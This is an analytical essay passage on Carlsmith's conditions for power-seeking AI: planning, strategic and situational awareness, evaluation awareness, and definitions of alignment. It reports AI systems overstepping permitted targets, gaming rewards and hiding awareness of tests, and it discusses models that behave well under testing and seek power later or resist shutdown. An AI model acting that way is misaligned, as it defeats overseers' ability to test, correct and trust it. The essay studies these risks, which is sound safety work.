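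The theorem also limits the error in the recovered model. Let *P* be the true probability of some result, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum shortfall, meaning that it achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if *P* is one half and the agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent, the recovered probability is within 0.1 of the true one. This limit is lower for agents that can handle longer goals or perform better.

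Agents need a world model to pursue multi-step goals, but not if they care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only this immediate concern, even a perfect one, need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes a fairly simple world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. The agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that randomize, although randomizing agents reveal a less accurate model. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered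 a fairly accurate model even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the agent's behavior contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without planning. No real system could store such a table for the whole world, so planning seems a likelier way to achieve varied goals, but this argument rests on practical limits rather than the theorem. The theorem strongly supports Carlsmith's expectation that general-purpose agents will have world models, and gives weaker support for expecting them to use those models to choose actions.

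### Looking for plans inside language models

Researchers can examine a trained system's internal activity to find out whether it uses a model of what comes next. Most of this work on language models has used poetry. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can write a good rhyming couplet more easily if it chooses the last word of the second line before starting that line.

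Researchers found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for possible rhymes were already active at the end of a poem's first line. In one poem, the model ended the second line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they artificially activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time, often restructuring the line to fit it. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

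*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two processes in this behavior. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a planned word. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. The study looked for both in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Using simpler methods than those used on Claude, it found that changing the activity at the end of the first line could change the rhyme across models. It found a similar effect in question answering, where the planned word might be an answer such as "whale".

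Backward planning most resembles Carlsmith's definition because it means choosing earlier steps for where they lead. The evidence for it is mixed. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found it in very simple cases. Some models have a feature for a word like "accountant" that causes them to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing the feature changes the article. When writing couplets, however, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

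*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in the Qwen-3 family of models. In the larger models (8 billion to 14 billion parameters), activating features for a new rhyme made the model end the line with that rhyme. The test then kept the words the model had written on the way to the new rhyme, but stopped activating the features before the model chose the last word. The models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so the words in between had apparently done little to prepare for the new one. The 60 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the test used only poems in which the model had already rhymed successfully.

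Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model relies on it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line in all three model families they studied, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced that activity with activity from another run, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, turned out to depend on it. This seems to conflict with the broader effects in *What's the plan?*. One possible explanation is that a strong artificial push can steer a model through a route it doesn't normally use.

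These studies examined fairly small models, and planning a rhyme a few words ahead is very different from planning a trip. They also looked for hidden planning, which *What's the plan?* calls "implicit". Explicit planning appears in the model's output, and recent agents write out pages of reasoning before they act. Failing to find a hidden plan for a couplet is therefore weak evidence about whether such an agent plans its work.

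### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system can have the ability to plan and still not pursue a goal very hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. Its score compares a model's actual result with the best result its abilities would allow. Random behavior scores 0 and full use of those abilities scores 1, so even a weak model can score 1. If picking blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, and a model's measuring skill would let it build a 17 cm tower, the model scores 0.5 for building a 16 cm one.

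Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. Repeated measurements would average out the errors. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the simulation randomly altered its actions or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers first tested each skill separately so that they could estimate how well the model should do when it combined them.

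Most models did less than they were capable of. They often took too few measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task, but took more when it was the whole task. Encouraging them in the instructions helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and their small shortfall might have been due to chance.

Everitt and colleagues queried these models in March and April 2025, and left out models that reason at length before answering because those models kept inventing the simulation's responses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but their distinction is still useful. Carlsmith's definition sets no minimum level of effort, so a model that measures each block once and gives up still counts as a planner. Meeting that definition is not enough to predict that a system will go to great lengths for its objectives.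 Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for using unsafe means to a distant end, and point out that many ethical principles depend on not pursuing a goal by every available means.

Recent agents can be much more persistent, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in AISI's Zero Energy test. An observer who assumed it chose steps because they led to the administrator's password could have predicted much of what it did, including that it would exploit the misconfigured router. For that task, it was surely close enough to a planner to meet Carlsmith's standard, and this conclusion doesn't depend on what future research finds about couplets.

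Its objective is less certain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objectives can also appear competent. A model that wanted the password would have attacked the network in the same way as one that wanted a high score from its testers. To tell them apart, the testers would need to run something like the experiment with the mouse, changing what earned the score and watching whether the model still went after the password.

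## What strategic awareness adds

A program can plan very well and still have no reason to seek power if its model of the world does not include power. Carlsmith's third condition, strategic awareness, excludes such programs. A planner meets this condition only if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of having power over people and their surroundings.

Carlsmith says such a planner could answer questions about as well as humans can, such as what would change if it had more computing power or what would happen if it resisted a shutdown.

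A good answer to the second question includes how people would react, so it can be a reason not to try. A system with strategic awareness might know that engineers would notice its resistance within minutes and retrain it, and that knowledge may keep it from resisting.

### Knowledge that enters into plans

AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. More processors would let it examine more moves and play better, but it can't plan to get them because they aren't part of its model. Switching off the machine mid-game would stop it from winning, and it can't plan to prevent that either.

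Carlsmith hasn't investigated self-driving cars, but he thinks they also lack strategic awareness, because their models of the world seem too narrow. A car that predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the curb has a model of people, but that model doesn't include the effects of having power over them.

To be strategically aware, a system must use its knowledge of power when it makes plans. Carlsmith notes that language models like GPT-3 might have sophisticated models of the world without using them to plan. Suppose a delivery company's software combines a language model that answers customers' questions with a separate program that plans the vans' routes. The language model may be able to explain how monopolies drive out their rivals, but the route planner never receives its output. The software as a whole has knowledge of power and makes plans, but it lacks strategic awareness. If an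 engineer connected the two parts so that the language model proposed the company's plans, the software might become strategically aware without learning any new facts.

Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he applies the same "close enough" standard to it as to planning. The phrase "about as well as humans can" allows for some range of ability, since a head of state understands power better than most people do.

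### Yudkowsky's version

Carlsmith refers readers to a closely related concept from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, "big-picture strategic awareness". The article of that name on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes an agent that knows that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that it exists in a complicated real world that can matter to its goals.

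An agent that knows it will take no further actions once its computer is off will, by default, look for ways to prevent a shutdown. If it can also model its programmers' beliefs and goals, it may look for ways to keep them from forming beliefs that would lead them to shut it down. Engineers would therefore need a solution to the shutdown problem by the time a system understands that a shutdown would end its actions, and a defense against deception by the time it can model its programmers.

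Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* combines this awareness with "cross-domain consequentialism", which means working backward from goals to actions in many different domains. Engineers might need to start worrying about the off switch once an agent has both. Carlsmith similarly pairs planning with strategic awareness, but his definition concerns the effects of having power, while most of Yudkowsky's list concerns the agent's nature and situation. Later researchers developed the self-knowledge into a separate concept.

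### Situational awareness

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra used "situational awareness" for a cluster of skills that includes making predictions about oneself, understanding the outside forces that shaped one, and understanding one's position relative to others who may have power over one. She placed examples on a spectrum. Computer-controlled video game characters show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. Dogs seem to understand that they are less likely to get in trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking. A college student who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades is further along.

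*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes situational awareness as a model's skill at identifying which general knowledge is relevant to itself and its current context, and applying it when choosing actions. For example, a model might use its knowledge of what its supervisors are looking for, or of how other copies of it might be deployed.

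Some accounts use situational awareness in place of Carlsmith's strategic awareness condition. Hadshar (2023), for example, lists situational awareness among the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. But a system could have either kind of awareness without the other.

A system that plans military campaigns could have strategic awareness without knowing that it is a program, who built it, or whether the war it is planning is real or an exercise. Its engineers might train it on centuries of wars but leave out everything about computers. It could still work out what would follow from capturing a port, bribing a general or cutting off a city's electricity, and plan accordingly.

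A simple customer service chatbot could be the opposite case. Its instructions include its name, its developer and the website where it runs, and it uses these facts to decide which questions to answer. It might even recognize the odd questions that testers ask. But it understands little about what money, authority or computing power would let it do, and it doesn't use the little it understands to make plans.

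The separation isn't complete. Carlsmith's second question is about the system's own shutdown, and the campaign planner doesn't know that anyone could shut it down. But it could still represent what happens when an army loses the headquarters that issues its orders, so it might defend the headquarters without knowing that it is a computer in the basement there.

The two properties also create different problems. Strategic awareness can give a planner a reason to seek power, while situational awareness can help it work out when people are watching. The campaign planner might try to seize power during an exercise, where its designers could catch it. A model with only situational awareness might cheat on its training tasks when it expected nobody to notice, even if it had no interest in power. Ngo and colleagues call this cheating "situationally-aware reward hacking". A planner with both properties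 could behave well during tests and seek power afterward.

### Why text is a poor way to keep a model ignorant

Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training AI systems on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit their understanding of their strategic situation. Such training rewards a model for predicting the next word. Cotra argues that a model could predict one newspaper's wedding announcements by memorizing them, but training it to predict many kinds of text accurately pushes it to learn deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work and how people think.

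Much of what people write is about power. Historians describe coups, business reporters explain takeovers, and court records show how embezzlers got caught. To predict such text well, a model needs some representation of what people gain by taking control and how others respond.

Developers could remove some of this material, but Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from other information in ways nobody anticipated. Cotra makes a similar argument about self-knowledge. Developers are likely to teach an assistant that it is a machine learning model, because this makes it more helpful. They also want models that can do machine learning research, which requires a detailed understanding of how people build and train such models. If developers censored the obvious sources, subtler clues would remain, and she thinks censoring every clue would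 dramatically reduce the model's economic value.

These arguments apply to general-purpose systems. A company that only needs to classify proteins can train a model on proteins, and the model will learn nothing about politics. But an assistant that negotiates with suppliers or plans a product launch needs to understand some of the things that make power useful.

A model that has read about something can't necessarily use the information. Given certain prompts, GPT-3 would output that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but Cotra notes that it couldn't consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Later models did better. Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of challenging questions about such topics. They also cite experiments in which language models acted on information from their training data,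 changing their output to match AI systems described there even though the descriptions included no examples of that output.

### Whether models recognize tests

Many measurements cover only one part of situational awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reports to Claude 3 Opus. During a test of whether it could retrieve information, the model speculated that the material was "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

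The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, covers seven components of situational awareness. In one part, models classify short excerpts as coming from testing or deployment. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues published a benchmark devoted to this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

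Li and colleagues updated this method for 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its likely purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure a model's performance. Models respond differently to different wordings, so the researchers picked the most effective questions for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

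The models responded partly to features that had little to do with testing. In one experiment, every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings. The wording of the question could also reverse the answer. When asked about the motive behind tasks from a software benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never said that it was to measure performance, but it usually identified the same tasks as part of a test when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of problems from real software projects.

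These scores show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they notice on their own. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither Li's team nor earlier researchers had tested.

To find out what models notice unprompted, developers often search the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in its training and 80 percent later on, according to Li and colleagues. But a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, reported both kinds of evidence in 2026:

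| Model | Reported evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Better than Opus 4.5 on the measure of written awareness, but often able to recognize tests without saying so |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that it considered it might be in a test, in about 29 percent of transcripts |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Significantly more written awareness than in earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Significant awareness, not always written |
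| GPT-6 Astra | Awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort |

The Opus 4.6 finding comes from a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from an online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic reported the Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 results in June. Forkast attributes the Astra figure to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which model is most aware. The Opus 4.6 result is the most instructive because it shows that a developer can't safely assume a model is less aware just because it expresses less awareness in writing.

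OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in all settings, and that readers should take the model's evaluation awareness into account.

A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness changed models' safety-relevant behavior.

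### What a test of strategic awareness would need

None of these tests measures strategic awareness. A model could identify every test correctly without understanding what it would gain by controlling a data center. Testers could start by asking both models and people Carlsmith's two questions, and others like them, and having experts compare the answers.

It would be harder to find out whether a model uses those answers in its plans. Researchers could give an agent a long task in a simulated company and vary what one kind of power does there. In one version, an administrator account would let the agent finish much sooner. In the other, the account would open only an empty archive, and the company's documents would say so. If the agent tried to get the account only in the first version, its plans would depend on what that kind of power does. This is the same reasoning as in Kenton and colleagues'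 experiment with the mouse on ice.

A negative result would be hard to interpret, because an agent that recognized the test might leave the account alone in both versions even if it knew what the account was good for. Evaluation awareness could therefore hide strategic awareness.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an APS system?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can operate a computer as well as write text. OpenAI says it can, for example, fill out online forms and update customer records. The model is a useful case for considering all three of Carlsmith's conditions.

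Astra's hacking ability probably qualifies as advanced capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra needs the right tools and access to hack but no step-by-step human guidance, which satisfies Carlsmith's requirement of nearly full automation. Whether Astra outperforms the best human teams against alert defenders is disputed.

It seems better to count the model's underlying hacking skill, even if OpenAI's safeguards reliably stop the public version from hacking. One could argue that the system as a whole, safeguards included, would then lack the skill. But Carlsmith wants to know how seriously to take a system's power-seeking if it occurs, and safeguards designed to stop users from misusing a model might not stop the model from acting on its own.

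Astra meets the planning condition more clearly, since completing AISI's Zero Energy attack took many steps that were useful only because they made later ones possible. Its objectives are uncertain, but the definition doesn't require us to know them.

Strategic awareness is the most disputed condition. People disagree about whether Astra uses knowledge of its own situation when it plans. It almost certainly has that knowledge, because a model that can break into a company's network can surely explain what more computing power would do for it, or how engineers would react if it resisted a shutdown.

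Hacking provides some evidence that it does, since a hacker gains control of one machine in order to reach the next. An agent that goes after an administrator's password because of what the password unlocks is planning with a model of one form of power. A skeptic could reply that this is like playing Go on a bigger board, because the network contains computers and accounts but no people, and Carlsmith's definition mentions power over humans too. But AlphaGo has no knowledge of anything beyond the board, while Astra has a great deal, and its reasoning about how people will grade it suggests that some of this knowledge affects its decisions.

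Carlsmith doesn't require a system to plan in all circumstances. If he doesn't require strategic awareness in all circumstances either, Astra probably qualifies as an APS system when it works on tasks like hacking. If the definition instead requires a planner to consider its power over people across a wide range of tasks, it is uncertain whether Astra qualifies.

Qualifying as an APS system would not make Astra misaligned. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would attack anything beyond the target they had permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. An APS system could stay within its permission because it has the right objectives, or because it recognizes that it is being tested.

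## Alignment defined as the absence of misaligned power-seeking

Astra's clean record in OpenAI's tests covers its behavior on the inputs it received there. Calling the model aligned is a larger claim, and how much larger depends on what "aligned" means. Carlsmith defines the word by what a system does not do, starting from the idea of unintended behavior.

### From unintended behavior to misaligned power-seeking

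Carlsmith separates the broad challenge of making AI good for the world from the narrower one of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. A system that behaves as intended could still be bad for the world, because designers can have bad intentions. He leaves "intend" vague, but assumes that designers generally don't want a system to lie, steal money, harm people or resist a shutdown ordered through the proper channels.

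Misaligned behavior is unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise. The designer didn't intend the loss, but the system was trying to make money, so its behavior was not misaligned. If it had instead bought the shares because it was trying to make as many trades as possible, the same loss would have come from misaligned behavior.

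Misaligned behavior is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to one giving a bad presentation.

Misaligned behavior can also do harm without threatening humanity's future. In Carlsmith's main example, an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a problem with its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. People in town B might suffer badly. But the system isn't trying to gain or keep control, so engineers can fix it.

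It would be misaligned power-seeking, however, if the system hacked into other computers to find better ways of getting electricity to town A, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it from the grid. Other examples on Carlsmith's list include making backup copies of itself, impersonating people, coordinating illicitly with other AI systems and making people more dependent on it. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name, since each of these gives a system more options.

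### Four standards

We also have to say which inputs a system must handle well before we can call the whole system aligned. Carlsmith defines an input as information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for a language model. Changing the numbers inside the model doesn't count as an input. He compares this to a soldier, who can be loyal even if some kinds of brain surgery would make him disloyal.

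The strictest standards cover all inputs compatible with the laws of physics, even absurdly unlikely ones. For example, it is physically possible for a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt to strike the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not for the laws of physics to change.

Even these standards don't require everything to turn out well, because there will always be inputs on which a system is deceived or its efforts backfire. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who wants to maximize the number of paperclips, building a system called Fred that wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even on inputs where its efforts destroy the paperclips or kill Bob.

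Let *P* be the set of all physics-compatible inputs and *R* the set of inputs the system will in fact receive. *M*(*x*) means that the system shows misaligned behavior on input *x*, and *S*(*x*) means that it shows misaligned power-seeking on *x*. The four standards are then:

| | All physics-compatible inputs | Inputs it will in fact receive |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned behavior | Fully aligned: for every *x* in *P*, not *M*(*x*) | Practically aligned: for every *x* in *R*, not *M*(*x*) |
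| No misaligned power-seeking | Fully PS-aligned: for every *x* in *P*, not *S*(*x*) | Practically PS-aligned: for every *x* in *R*, not *S*(*x*) |

Each standard on the left implies the one to its right, because *R* is part of *P*. Each standard in the top row implies the one below it, because misaligned power-seeking is a kind of misaligned behavior. A fully aligned system therefore meets all four standards, and practical PS-alignment is the weakest of them.

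Full PS-alignment and practical alignment don't imply each other. If the grid system neglects town B in a storm that really happens, but would never seek power on any input, it is fully PS-aligned but not practically aligned. A second grid system might serve both towns as intended the whole time it is in use, even though it would have taken over a neighboring utility's computers in a kind of storm that never came. That system is practically aligned but not fully PS-aligned.

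Carlsmith expects a planner with problematic objectives to lack full PS-alignment as well as full alignment, because power would usually help it achieve those objectives. But he presents this as an empirical hypothesis, and the first grid system is an example of how it could be false.

A system that nobody uses receives no inputs, so it would meet the practical standards automatically. To rule this out, *R* for a system still in the laboratory is the set of inputs it would receive in use. The researcher Nate Soares, restating the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, writes of systems that would be practically PS-aligned "if deployed", and Carlsmith's own premise has the same condition.

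### How the number of inputs matters

Suppose a system seeks power in a misaligned way on one in ten million of its users' inputs, and the inputs are independent. If it receives a million inputs a day, we should expect 36.5 failures among the 365 million it receives in a year, and the chance of a year with no failures is practically zero.

If the same system receives only a thousand inputs a day, the expected number of failures in a year is 0.0365, and the chance of no failures is about 96 percent. But the standard applies to every input the system will receive, and over twenty years at this rate, the chance of no failures falls to about 48 percent.

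The system itself is the same in both cases. Practical PS-alignment therefore belongs to a system together with its inputs, as Carlsmith notes in a footnote. A developer can't establish it once and pass it on to customers with the software. If a thousand customers each send a thousand inputs a day, each has a 96 percent chance of seeing no failures in a year, but together they should expect 36.5 failures. Carlsmith similarly notes that each decision to deploy AI may add little risk, but the risks accumulate over time and across many companies and governments.

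Testing would have to be very extensive to catch this flaw. The invented system has about a 90 percent chance of passing a million tests without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

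Assuming that failures are independent is also optimistic. A hurricane could put every copy of a grid system into the same unusual situation on the same day, and someone who wanted to trigger the failure could search for an input that causes it.

A fully PS-aligned system avoids these problems because nobody has to predict or control which inputs it will receive. Carlsmith says practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but that building a system that would seize power in *some* possible circumstances is at least a red flag about the project.

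### Other definitions of alignment

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment". A system that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An aligned system doesn't have to like what the operator likes, but it must have some idea of what the operator wants and act on that idea. Because the definition concerns the system's motives, better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

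Carlsmith thinks intent alignment is a promising route to full alignment, but a system could be fully aligned without it. A cleaning robot that follows a fixed routine and switches itself off whenever anything unusual happens might never do anything misaligned, even though it has no model of what its owner wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called a system misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want, which would seem to include the robot. He might reply that the robot is too simple for the question to make sense, since he says alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability. Under Carlsmith's definitions, a system has to *do* something wrong to be misaligned. Even a computer that never does anything meets all four standards, so they measure safety and not usefulness.

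The two definitions also treat confinement differently. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean avoiding a difference in preferences between an AI system and its operator, and deliberately excludes measures such as putting the system in a very secure box. By contrast, a system is practically PS-aligned, whatever its preferences, if the box keeps out every input that would lead it to seek power.

Sharing human values is a more demanding requirement than avoiding misaligned power-seeking. In a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom said that a superintelligent system will eventually escape any confinement, so its safety has to come from sharing our values. Carlsmith finds this a strange condition to impose on a cleaning robot or a financial manager, neither of which needs to know its owner's political views or taste in romantic partners. When such a system receives an input that its designers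 didn't plan for, it could shut down in a controlled way or ask a person what to do.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposes an *omni test*, in which designers ask what a system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it might then act destructively, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. Yudkowsky compares this to rocket software. If NASA engineers found that a rare alignment of four planets would make their code crash and the engines explode, they would conclude that something more general was wrong with the code, even if the next such alignment was a century away. Yudkowsky still recommends physical barriers as a second line of defense, but holds that the system's safety shouldn't depend on them.

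Carlsmith asks how a system behaves with the capabilities it actually has. He resists the omnipotence test partly on conceptual grounds, because he doubts that most agents have a single "omnipotent version". His examples include MuZero, the Coca-Cola company and his mother's dog. He prefers to ask what happens under a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining. A system is not fully aligned if ordinary inputs could make it more capable and lead it to misbehave. But if its engineers make it more capable by retraining it, they have to check its alignment again.

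Under this narrower scope, a system can be fully PS-aligned merely because it isn't capable enough to seek power on any input it could receive, even though its next version might be dangerous. Yudkowsky's test is designed to catch this problem early. Carlsmith's standard is easier to apply to a system that people are about to use, but passing it is little evidence that the system's successors will be safe.

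### Controlling objectives, capabilities and circumstances

Carlsmith divides the work of achieving practical PS-alignment into two tasks. Designers have to find a set of inputs on which the system's objectives don't lead to misaligned power-seeking, and then they and others have to keep the system's inputs within that set. The larger the set, the less they need to control its inputs.

They can work on the system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances. With the grid system, they might retrain it to care about both towns in every storm, make sure it lacks the skill to hack other computers, or hand control to human operators when a storm approaches.

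Designers usually influence an objective through a substitute for what they want, such as a score, examples or people's ratings. If a system pursues the substitute hard enough, doing well on it may no longer mean achieving the real aim. When researchers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

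These failures were easy to see and fairly easy to fix. Carlsmith expects the problem to get harder as systems improve, because much of their value lies in finding solutions that people wouldn't think of. Designers can't easily anticipate how such solutions will depart from what they wanted.

A system that understands what people want may still be misaligned. Suppose engineers reward a sophisticated system with bananas for behaving well. It may learn what they mean by good behavior, perhaps understanding it better than they do, and still care only about bananas.

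Even when the score captures exactly what the designers want, a search for systems that score well can find one with a different objective, as in Hubinger's maze example. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want things like sex and social status, and many use birth control. In a simulation that Carlsmith cites, trees protected creatures from predators. The creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

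He gives several reasons to expect training to produce such substitutes. They may be simpler than the true aim, and they may give faster feedback. For example, researchers found it hard to train a system to finish levels of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which require a long series of correct steps. Rewarding the system for finding things it couldn't predict helped. Many different objectives could also lead a strategically aware system to behave well in training, since good behavior might get it deployed. On the other hand, the systems that score best might be the ones whose objectives match what the score measures. Designers can also search for inputs that reveal bad objectives.

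Another option is to aim for short-term objectives, which give a system little use for power that is slow to acquire. Carlsmith thinks this might well help, and that designers may find it easier to check how long-term a system's objectives are than exactly what they are. But a capable system can do a lot of harm in an hour. Companies and governments also have long-term goals and will want systems that pursue them. Training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce long-term objectives by default.

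A less capable system is easier to predict and correct. It also has more reason to cooperate, because an attempt to deceive or overpower people would probably fail. Designers can limit a system's capabilities by specializing it or by restricting what it learns in use. Someone who learns how to break into bank accounts may start to consider plans that had never occurred to him, and new skills could change a system's behavior in the same way. Keeping the system's weights fixed would help, but users may want systems that remember and learn on the job.

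Any method that depends on a system's limited capability may stop working as developers build more capable systems. One response is to use safe systems to work out how to make the next ones safe. Carlsmith warns that these systems may also fail to find an adequate plan, and that developers may then build even more capable systems in the hope that those will find one.

**Circumstances.** People already manage others who don't share their objectives by limiting what they can do and by changing their incentives. A homeowner pays a contractor for his work and doesn't give him access to her bank account. He could still try to steal from her, but the risk of legal punishment makes that not worthwhile. Similar arrangements might work for an APS system, depending on its abilities. If the contractor were a superb hacker who never got caught, neither safeguard would work.

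### Why Carlsmith expects unusual difficulty

Building something that works is usually easier than building something that works safely. For example, people built planes that flew before they built planes that flew reliably in bad weather. Carlsmith expects a similar gap with APS systems and thinks several features of the problem make it worse.

Engineers design a bridge part by part, using physical principles to predict how it will behave under loads they haven't tried. Developers can't do this for a neural network found by automatic search. Researchers are learning more about what happens inside such networks, but developers don't need that knowledge to train larger models, or probably to sell them. Even a good understanding of how a network works might not be enough to predict its behavior, just as a programmer who knows exactly how a chess program works can't predict its moves if it plays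 better than she does.

The system may also be trying to pass its tests. Carlsmith considers computer security the closest comparison, since it too has to anticipate an intelligent opponent. He cites a 2017 bargaining experiment in which AI agents that had not been programmed to deceive learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a "compromise".

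APS systems leave little room for the trial and error that made aviation safe. Carlsmith finds the safety records of nuclear plants and of laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens far from comforting.

Carlsmith thinks full PS-alignment of APS systems will be very difficult, especially if developers continue to build them by search. He finds practical PS-alignment harder to assess, because it depends on how objectives, capabilities and circumstances interact. According to the Alignment Newsletter, one reader, Shah, was more optimistic than Carlsmith about the possible remedies, while another, Soares, was more pessimistic and expected that people wouldn't solve alignment in time.

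Commercial pressure provides some protection. Nobody will buy cleaning robots that kill cats, so if designers can't give such robots the right objectives, we should expect few of them to be sold and few cats to be killed. But this pressure acts on failures that people see before they buy. Carlsmith is more worried about systems that are useful and well-behaved in testing but misbehave when they receive the wrong input after deployment.

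### Hard cases for the definitions

Designers can intend a result without foreseeing the details, as AlphaGo's designers intended it to play well without foreseeing its every move. It is harder to say what designers intend when they expect a system to seek power in ways they don't want, but release it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended, but admits that he has no principled way to separate intended from unintended behavior in such cases. His choice seems right, because if every foreseen failure counted as intended, a reckless company could make its system count as aligned just by predicting how it would fail.

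In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a related case in which Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. It will make his company thrive, but he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, and so do many others. The systems eventually devote all the universe's resources to keeping 21st-century businesses going. Grace argues that this outcome is hard to classify as misuse, misalignment or accident, because it depended both on what the systems valued and on what people like Bob knowingly chose.

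The systems' behavior still fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking, provided that their designers didn't intend it (Bob is only a customer). But the label describes only part of what went wrong. Even if somebody invented a way to build safer systems, Bob might not buy one that made his business less profitable.

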